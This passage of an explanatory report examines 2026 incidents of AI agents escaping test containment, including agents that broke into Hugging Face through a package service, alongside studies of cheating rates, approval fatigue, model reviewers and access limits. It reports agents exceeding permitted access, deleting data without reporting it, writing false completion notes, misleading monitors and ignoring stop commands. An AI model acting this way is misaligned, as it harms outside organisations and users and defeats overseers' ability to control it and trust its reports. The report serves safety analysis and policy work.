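The combination itself looks less rare, because its parts aren't independent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the three conditions has a 10% chance of arising in a round of testing. If they were independent, all three would occur together in one round in 1,000. But an impossible task gives a persistent model more time to search, and an agent that searches longer is more likely to find other agents' messages. If the first condition still has a 10% chance, but each of the others becomes 50% likely once the one before it has occurred, all three will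 occur together in one round in 40.

The earlier incidents also suggest that the July incident was not an outlier. In May, the agents that looked for a way onto the internet were working on a spreadsheet and a missing data file, not on ExploitGym. OpenAI concluded that the July incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop reports. Anthropic's models attacked outside companies in tests the same year, with different tools and different human mistakes. The July incident was unusual in its size and in how well the agents worked together, but agents had gone outside their tasks before when they got stuck.

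The independent investigation did not examine whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern, because that was outside its scope. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

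The absence of safeguards during the incident is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI had left them off on purpose. A company that wants to measure a model's full capabilities has to test it without the filters, and will often do so with its newest models, before it knows how capable they are. The same conditions are therefore likely to recur whenever a company measures a new model's hacking skill, unless it changes how it contains and monitors the test.

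## Checks between a proposed action and its effect

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were running without several of the checks that OpenAI's products normally have. In a product, the operator's instructions may keep the model from proposing a harmful action. If the model proposes one anyway, a person may have to approve it, or another model may review it. A network filter, a spending cap or an access token's scope may then block it. If the action still goes through, somebody may be able to repair the damage.

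In the example of the customer record migration, the comparison of the two databases stopped halfway, but the agent recorded "migration verified" and now proposes to delete the old database.

| Check | What it relies on | What happens when the note is false |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to delete only after verification | The model's own judgment | The model trusts its note and proposes the deletion |
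| Approval by a person | Whatever the prompt displays | Someone who sees only the agent's summary will probably approve |
| Review by another model | The agent's explanation, its commands or both | A reviewer that reads the note may accept it as evidence |
| A token that can't delete databases | The request and the token | The database service refuses |
| A backup that the agent can't reach | The stored copy | The company restores the old database |

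The false note can defeat the first three checks because they may depend on the agent's account of its work. It doesn't affect the token or the backup, which work equally well whether the agent is right, mistaken or lying. However, the token also blocks the deletion when the migration has succeeded, so a person then has to delete the old database by hand.

### Instructions to the model

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three prompts to test how much instructions reduce cheating. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the prompt made four cheat more in some cases.

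OpenAI reports a much larger effect. After the Hugging Face incident, it built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and system prompt from its production version of ChatGPT, compared with the lighter, generic prompts it uses to test research models. (Another passage in the same technical report credits the Codex harness and prompt instead.)

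OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, and it ran them when it already knew what behavior to look for. It changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show how much the instructions contributed. OpenAI also gives no absolute rates. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part, and one agent was enough to find the exposed tokens.

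An instruction to ask for approval is also weaker than an approval step, which the harness enforces. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

### Approval by a person

An approval step works only if the person can tell what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains.

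An agent's request to take an action can look fine even when its earlier steps have made that action wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Partway through the job, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, and only someone who knows how the agent made the report can see the problem.

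Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of which broke the user's rules. They compared four versions of the approval prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
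| The user's original rules and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The last step, which only reorganized those facts, may have helped too, but the study was too small to be sure. In the last two versions, the history came from software that records the agent's actions without reading its descriptions of them, so a false description couldn't change the history. Even with the best version, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

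The software must also carry out the same action that the person approved. Course slides from UT Austin describe how to enforce this when an agent publishes grades. The software computes a digest, a short code derived from the exact scores and recipients, and ties the approval to it. If the agent changes a score afterwards, the digest no longer matches and the approval doesn't count.

People at work see far more than 12 requests, and nearly all are harmless. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they seem willing to disagree when they have something substantial to read. A careful reviewer would also approve most routine commands, so the 97% figure doesn't prove carelessness.

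Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own at risk, so developers may be more careful with real projects. Anthropic also published these figures to support making automatic review the default. But the decline within a session is hard to explain by the setting alone, and it is consistent with approval fatigue.

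Many users stop approving actions one at a time. Claude Code originally asked for approval of each action by default, but the Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic study, shows that experienced users increasingly let it run without any manual approval. According to jc-aiwiki, a site that summarizes the study, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 or more did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%.

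So experienced users seem to be supervising agents instead of approving their actions in advance. That may be a sensible use of their attention, but they can't stop an action that has already finished. In interviews and a survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that how closely people watch an agent depends on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, time, and fatigue.

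Standing rules might solve the problem, since people could make each decision once, while they are paying attention. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

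The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. But the people who set them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than people who approved every action separately. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through, users approved 133. A "never" rule doesn't depend on anyone's attention later, but few people chose it.

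Asking an agent whether it broke any rules may not help a suspicious user much. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI questioned five models about banned shortcuts they had taken, the models called the behavior wrong less than half the time.

### Review by another model

An automatic reviewer doesn't get tired, but the agent's explanation may persuade it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's prose and its tool results so the reviewer will "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". Including the removed text made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went too far.

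Removing that text also hides useful evidence. In the migration example, the reviewer could see that the agent had run a comparison, but not that the comparison had stopped halfway. Hossain and colleagues' monitor is meant to avoid this by recording the effects of each action itself. It returns "unknown" when its record is incomplete, and in their test it blocked these actions as well as those it classified as violations. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations and cut the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

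Some monitors read the agent's private reasoning as well. AISI uses one to look for cheating in its tests, and treats the cheating rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. Reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking command, but it can also mislead the monitor. Anthropic's monitor overlooked most of Mythos 5's actions because the model had reasoned that everything was simulated. Monitors with and without access to the reasoning fail in different ways, so using both is probably better than choosing one.

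In an early evaluation, Anthropic's reviewer missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but treated a vague request, such as one to clean up a code change, as permission for it.

In the later experiment, automatic review blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, if the people had been no more attentive than before. That is a small gain for more than a thousand interruptions, although a person who knows the project might catch more.

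Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users mostly choose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

OpenAI's equivalent, auto-review, has another model examine tool calls that need elevated permissions. It then blocks a risky call or sends it to the user for confirmation. OpenAI ran it on some of the agents' records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. This result is preliminary too, and a replay can't show what the agents would have done after being stopped. Requests for confirmation also help only if a user is available to answer, and often nobody is during a run lasting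 several days.

An agent may try again after a refusal, and other agents may copy the attempt. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' earlier submissions. Most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. A reviewer should therefore hide rejected attempts from other agents where it can. Anthropic's system also limits retries by going back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

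### Hard limits

Hard limits check properties of the request, such as its destination, amount or operation. A $50 spending cap blocks a $60 purchase however good the agent's reasons sound, and a request with an expired token fails even if the agent describes the task as urgent.

A check written in ordinary code can still depend on what the agent reports. For example, a company's software might pay for office chairs because the agent recorded their arrival. The source of the facts matters, not whether a program or a person applies the rule. In the migration example, the database service could compare the two databases itself and block the deletion unless they matched. The check would then not depend on the agent's note, and a successful migration could finish without waiting for a person.

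A limit also covers only what its designers thought to include. In July, agents got past OpenAI's network controls through the package service.

### Putting cheating rates into the formula

The value of a check depends on how often the model misbehaves. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates among the 20 models ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

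In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. The job looked complete, but on a real system the other team would have lost its file.

Suppose a company runs each model 1,000 times. The harness carries out every action unless a check stops it, so x is 1, and the check stops 90% of the cheating. The earlier formula then gives:

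GPT-6.2 Astra: 1,000 × 0.008 × 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.8

Gemini 3.8 Flash: 1,000 × 0.628 × 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 62.8

Without the check, the models would cheat in 8 and 628 runs. So Astra with no check at all does better than Flash with a good one. To bring Flash down to 0.8, the check would have to stop about 99.87% of its cheating. If it stopped only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, about 543 cheating runs would get through. At the automatic reviewer's 89%, about 69 would. (Cheating may be harder to spot than a plainly dangerous command, in which case both numbers are too low.)

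These figures can't be read as everyday rates. Each scenario has to offer a way to cheat in order to measure cheating, while many real tasks offer no tempting shortcut. If only one real task in 20 offered one, and Flash cheated on those tasks at the measured rate and never on others, it would cheat in about 31 of 1,000 runs instead of 628. But real tasks can also last longer, which gives an agent more chances to cheat. The average also counts every scenario equally, regardless of how common that kind of work is.

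The measurements are also imprecise. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be explained by this imprecision, so the ranking is useful for telling those models apart. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

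It also matters who looks for cheating and how. Kouremetis cites a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one set of hacking tasks. In Kouremetis's own experiment, which had individually audited runs and no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of passes involved cheating.

### Repair afterwards

Repair lowers L, the average loss from each harmful action that gets through, but doesn't change how many do. Someone has to notice the problem first, and logs are more reliable evidence of it than the agent's own report. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that involve both overreach and deception, but in none of the collected cases did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase evidence from the logs. Routine monitoring could therefore have caught them all. However, a collection of known incidents can't include any that an agent hid successfully.

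How much somebody can repair depends on the effect:

- **Deleted data with a backup** is the easiest case, because the owner loses only the most recent changes and the time it takes to restore the rest.
- **Sent messages** can't be unread. The sender can post a correction, which may not reach everyone who saw the original. A website can take down a published file, but perhaps too late, as PyPI did with Mythos 5's package.
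- **Leaked secrets** vary. A company can replace a leaked password, which makes the old one useless even though it is still public. It can't do the same for a customer's medical history.
- **Settled payments** are reversible in principle, since returning the same amount makes up for most of the loss, but the payer may not be able to get the money back.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives a rough idea of how often each level of harm occurs. The site collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents, and a language model sorted them by severity. About 41% involved no real damage, 38.1% a recoverable loss, 17.1% a real cost to recover, and 3.4% irreversible or critical harm.

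The small last group could still account for most of the loss. Suppose a recoverable loss costs $10, a more significant one $1,000 and a severe one $100,000. The average complaint would then cost about $3,575, with severe cases contributing $3,400, or 95%. These amounts are invented, but severe cases would make up most of the loss under any similar assumption.

There is good reason to save people's attention for actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic's automatic mode already does this in part. It lets the agent edit files inside a project without review, because the user can inspect and reverse the edits through version control. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

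A delay can also make an otherwise irreversible action reversible for a while. An email program could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them, and a hosting company could keep a deleted database for two days, as Railway did for deletions made through its website. The delay works even if the agent described the action falsely, as long as somebody finds out in time.

Anthropic chose a stricter rule for sending code or secrets outside the company. Its reviewer is never supposed to approve such an action, so a user who wants it has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. But the reviewer is a model, and it can block a command only if it detects that the command would send the data out.

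## What has stayed bounded as agents spread since 2024

A chat assistant without tools can't send code outside the company, so it needs no rule against doing so. In 2024 most people used products with this kind of built-in limit. Many of the products they use in late 2026 have tools, so someone has to set limits on what those products can do.

### Thirty agents and five levels of autonomy

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, describes 30 prominent agents as of December 31, 2025. Of these, 24 launched or received major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Twelve are chat products with tools, five operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 automate work inside businesses.

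The index rates autonomy on a scale based on the user's role, taken from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). The hotel examples here are only illustrations.

| Level | User's role | Booking a hotel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user picks the hotel and tells the agent to fill in the form |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the search |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans the stay and asks about preferences |
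| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything but asks before paying |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books the room while the user watches |

Chat products mostly operate at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents operate at levels 1 and 2 while a customer sets them up, but often at levels 3 to 5 once they are running. For example, ChatGPT Agent asks the user before a checkout, whereas Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, works on its own once it has a task.

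These levels don't measure what an agent can access or change. A level 2 agent with permission to delete databases could do far more damage than a level 5 agent that can only read weather forecasts.

Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing for only nine of the 30 agents. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. According to the AI Agent Index website, developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself, not just the underlying model, for only four of the 13 most autonomous agents. The researchers used public documents and didn't test the products, so some companies may have protections they haven't described.

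The 2024 edition of the AI Agent Index covered 67 systems, and the 2025 edition covered 30. The 2025 edition left out research prototypes and specialized agents, and required either wide public interest or a major developer, so the drop doesn't mean there were fewer agents. The figure of 24 out of 30 isn't a growth rate either, since companies tend to update their prominent products often.

### What the tools do and who uses them

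Better evidence of the change comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting agents to tools. Developers publish programs called MCP servers, which offer these tools. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public servers and sorted them by whether they read data, analyze it or change something. The last group, action tools, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

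Much of the rise came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a computer. General-purpose tools like these grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Agents also help build the tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein could match only about a fifth of the servers to download counts, and counted each download as one use of every tool on the server. A developer who downloads a server to try it once counts as much as a company that uses it every day. The data also leave out companies' private tools.

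OpenAI's own figures show that agents were spreading quickly but still far from universal. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of Codex grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Yet fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts had used it in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of users with business accounts and nearly everyone at OpenAI.

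In one week in June, Codex used at least one tool in 60.3% of turns (a turn is one request and its response), and ChatGPT did so in 21.9%. The ChatGPT figure includes simple web searches, so the share of chat turns that changed anything outside the conversation must be lower. In most chat turns, it was still up to the user to act on the answer.

### Five limits of a 2024 chatbot

The typical chatbot of 2024 had five limits that mattered here. (This simplifies a little, since some chat products could already search the web.)

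| Limit in 2024 | Common products in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A person carries out each step | Depends on the product and its settings |
| Effects end with the session | Gone |
| No money | Holds unless somebody supplies a means of payment |
| No accounts | Depends on what the user has connected, or on the machine's logins |
| No network | Gone in browser agents, a setting in many coding agents |

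Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, which usually include whether to run a command that deletes a folder.

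**The end of the session.** Saved memories now carry over to later conversations, and even without them, an edited file stays edited.

An agent with no card, token or wallet can't spend money, however misleading its output is. This limit has probably held up best, because giving an agent access to money is usually a separate, deliberate decision. Some browser agents also ask the user before making a payment.

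**Accounts.** Users can keep an agent out of their accounts, but they have more than one setting to check. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated connector, through a browser with the user's login, or through code with an access token. Someone who turns off the connector may still leave another route open. On a programmer's computer, the agent may not need a new login. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes a warning from the documentation of local MCP servers that a server "runs with your user account permissions".

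**Network.** A browser agent needs a network connection, but a coding agent can often work in a container without one. ChatGPT Agent falls in between, with a browser for websites and a terminal with limited network access.

A setting that blocks an agent from a company's live database can protect it as well as never building database access, as long as software enforces the setting and the agent can't change it. But somebody has to choose that setting, which isn't necessary with a chatbot that has no database access. If 10,000 companies each have to block an agent this way and 1% get it wrong, 100 databases are exposed.

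### Limits outside the agent

Agents also face limits that other people control, such as websites refusing them. Hugging Face, for example, rejected some of the agents' registrations as bots. But a site can refuse an agent only if it can tell that the visitor is an agent. In the index, seven of the 30 agents publish stable details that sites can use to identify them, while six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so a site can verify where they came from.

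Many sites also list the pages automated programs should avoid in a file called robots.txt. Agents acting for a user often ignore it. Perplexity defends this by comparing its assistant to a human assistant, who would be free to visit the page. Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent, and has since sued the company. If courts accept Perplexity's comparison, sites may have to rely on technical barriers that also inconvenience people.

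Human reviewers remain common, especially in business. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68% allowed their agents no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and found signs of human involvement in 73%. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex, where a mistake may be harder to spot. (Claude made these classifications from individual calls, and could see that a person was involved but not how carefully they looked.)

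*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 everyday and work tasks. In their written answers, participants tended to prefer that AI do much of the work while a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Yet products are prompting users for approval less often. Cursor reports that its automatic review interrupts the user at least once in about 7% of chats.

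Payment rules still let banks refuse transactions and cardholders dispute them. Stein counted 47 public MCP servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, about a 34-fold increase. Agent tools as a whole grew about 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown about as fast as the rest. Stein also found a trend toward cryptocurrency tools, which is worrying because the protections of card payments mostly don't apply to cryptocurrency.

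Legal liability gives companies a reason to prevent harmful actions, although it applies only after one has happened. In the Air Canada case it was clear who should pay, because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. With agents, one company may supply the model, another the agent and a third the permissions. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, whose customers build their own agents on its platform. HubSpot can't foresee every use and its customers can't inspect the model, so each could plausibly blame the other.

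Long tasks are also still unreliable. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if a classifier judged that the user had succeeded and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Sessions met this standard 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice and 28% to 33% when the user had at least intermediate knowledge of the task. Sessions were at least partially successful 77% of the time for novices and about 91% for the more knowledgeable users. The true success rate is hard to determine because some good work leaves no hard evidence, while a patch that passes its tests without fixing the problem could count as verified.

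Agents' unreliability makes people reluctant to give them large jobs, but it is a poor safeguard because an agent that fails halfway through a migration can do more damage than one that finishes. This limit on job size is also weakening. Johnston and colleagues found a nearly tenfold increase during the first half of 2026 in the share of individual Codex users who had given it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours.

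Cost probably limits some use as well. Codex produced 99.8% of the tokens (the units of text that models read and write) that OpenAI's employees generated with Codex and ChatGPT. The share was 63.3% for business customers and 16.5% for individuals. OpenAI doesn't ration its employees' use, but those employees also know the tools unusually well and have colleagues who can help, so cost alone can't explain the gap.

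### Whether to restrict affordances in advance

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research want companies to examine each affordance before giving it to an AI system. They focus on access because nobody yet understands well enough how a model's capabilities and propensities lead to a loss of control, and a company can restrict access today without that understanding.

Suppose a team wants its coding agent to use the live customer database. Under this approach, the team would first ask whether the task needs that access. If so, it would list what the agent could do with the access, including harmful actions, and then reduce the agent's permissions. For example, it might give the agent a read-only copy with the customers' names removed.

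The list is easy to write for a database but nearly impossible for a browser. Stein sees a similar problem for regulation, since a cryptocurrency transfer tool has a clear purpose and risk, while a browser can download either a necessary file or malware. General-purpose tools now make up half of tool downloads, so a review that approves or rejects whole tools will often be too crude. Stein suggests that permissions could depend on the context of each call, and that developers or regulators could require a person to authenticate large transfers and other consequential actions.

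One objection to relying on access reviews is that capable systems will acquire access nobody grants them. The July attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence for this, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate users into granting more access. But OpenAI's agents got out through a service the company had given them, and a review of that service's connections could have found the route. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against superficial reviews than against reviewing access at all.

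Restrictions also make agents less useful. Johnston and colleagues suggest that adoption depends partly on access to the relevant files and systems, so an agent that has to ask for each file may not be worth using. How much usefulness is lost depends on what a company restricts. In Anthropic's study of tool calls, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Requiring approval for just those calls would let more than 99% of calls run without interruption. That makes it a reasonable first step, though it wouldn't catch harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps.

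Others would put resilience first because they expect some restrictions to fail and some developers not to adopt them. Backups, fast detection and emergency plans help whatever the cause. Stix and colleagues partly agree. They expect economic and strategic pressure to keep widening AI systems' access until some have enough to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. They therefore recommend emergency response plans and monitoring as well as limits on access. But resilience can't undo a leak, so restricting access beforehand protects private data better.

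### The case against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that some agents shouldn't exist. (Melanie Mitchell, quoted earlier, is a different person.) All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into the following year.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risks to people increase as users give up control. If a model only answers questions, an error produces a wrong answer. If it also chooses tools, an error can lead it to choose the wrong one, and errors can build on each other over many steps. At the highest level of autonomy on their scale, a system writes and runs its own code beyond any limits set in advance, which could let it override human control. They accept that some benefits, such as how much an agent can help, also grow with autonomy, but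 they conclude that semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

How much this would rule out depends on how the phrase "beyond predefined constraints" is read. The table describes the top level as a model that creates and executes new code, which would cover every ordinary coding agent. The text is narrower, and under it a coding agent in a secure sandbox would probably be acceptable. The practical question is then whether the agent can escape the sandbox.

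Anthropic's study serves as a reply to Mitchell and colleagues, though it wasn't written as one. It argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. This is persuasive for slow or reversible work. A programmer can let an agent edit files for half an hour and then reject the result. It is much less persuasive for the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds and left little chance to intervene before the data was gone. Intervention also requires someone to be watching, and even though the attack on Hugging Face went on for days, the people running the agents didn't respond in time.

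### Tests and ordinary use

The most serious incidents of 2026 happened in evaluations where developers had turned off safeguards and asked models to hack. In ordinary use, the known harm from agents' own mistakes has mostly been deleted data and leaked secrets. Stein's examples include agents that deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Criminals have also manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

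One explanation is that normal safeguards work and that customers rarely give agents tasks that might lead them to attack anyone. OpenAI's preliminary finding that production settings cut such attacks more than a hundredfold supports this. The Anthropic study is also reassuring, because it found at least one safeguard in 80% of tool calls and rated the vast majority of calls as low-risk.

However, evaluators keep transcripts and sometimes review them closely, while a small company may never find out why its data disappeared. When Anthropic contacted two of the organizations its models had broken into, neither had noticed. Victims of a customer's agent might not notice either. A low rate can also add up to many events. At 0.8%, an agent that makes 10,000 tool calls takes 80 irreversible actions, though most may be routine emails. The study covers late 2025 and early 2026, before the summer's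 incidents and the release of more capable models.

The deletions and leaks are better evidence of what users face now than the evaluations, which are more informative about what agents can do when their limits fail. Neither source gives a rate of serious harm per task. To estimate that rate, researchers would need both incident reports from ordinary use and the number of tasks agents attempted, but developers publish little data on either.

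### The European investigations

European regulators now have to decide whether the law covers incidents during testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their risks, and the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce that requirement since August 2, 2026. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organizations.

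Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In its first requests to developers of advanced models, the office asked, among other things, whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal EU proceedings could open that month or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The European Commission said it had only sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

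The difficulty is that Article 2(8) of the Act, as Apollo Research quotes it, exempts research, testing or development done before a model is "placed on the market or put into service". Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both companies' tests, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

There are at least two arguments against this reading. The exemption doesn't cover real-world testing, and an agent that attacks a real company is arguably no longer in a laboratory. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, told MLex (2026) that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. But OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't set out to test their models on real companies, and it isn't clear whether an accident counts as real-world testing.

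The other route is to treat use inside a company as release. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Apollo Research reads the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, though it acknowledges some uncertainty about general-purpose models. On this view, the rules would cover a model that staff already use for their work but might not cover one still in its first tests.

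Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said the Commission's case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty". He wants the law updated if the exemption turns out to be broad, because he believes the danger begins once the technology exists, even before a company sells it.
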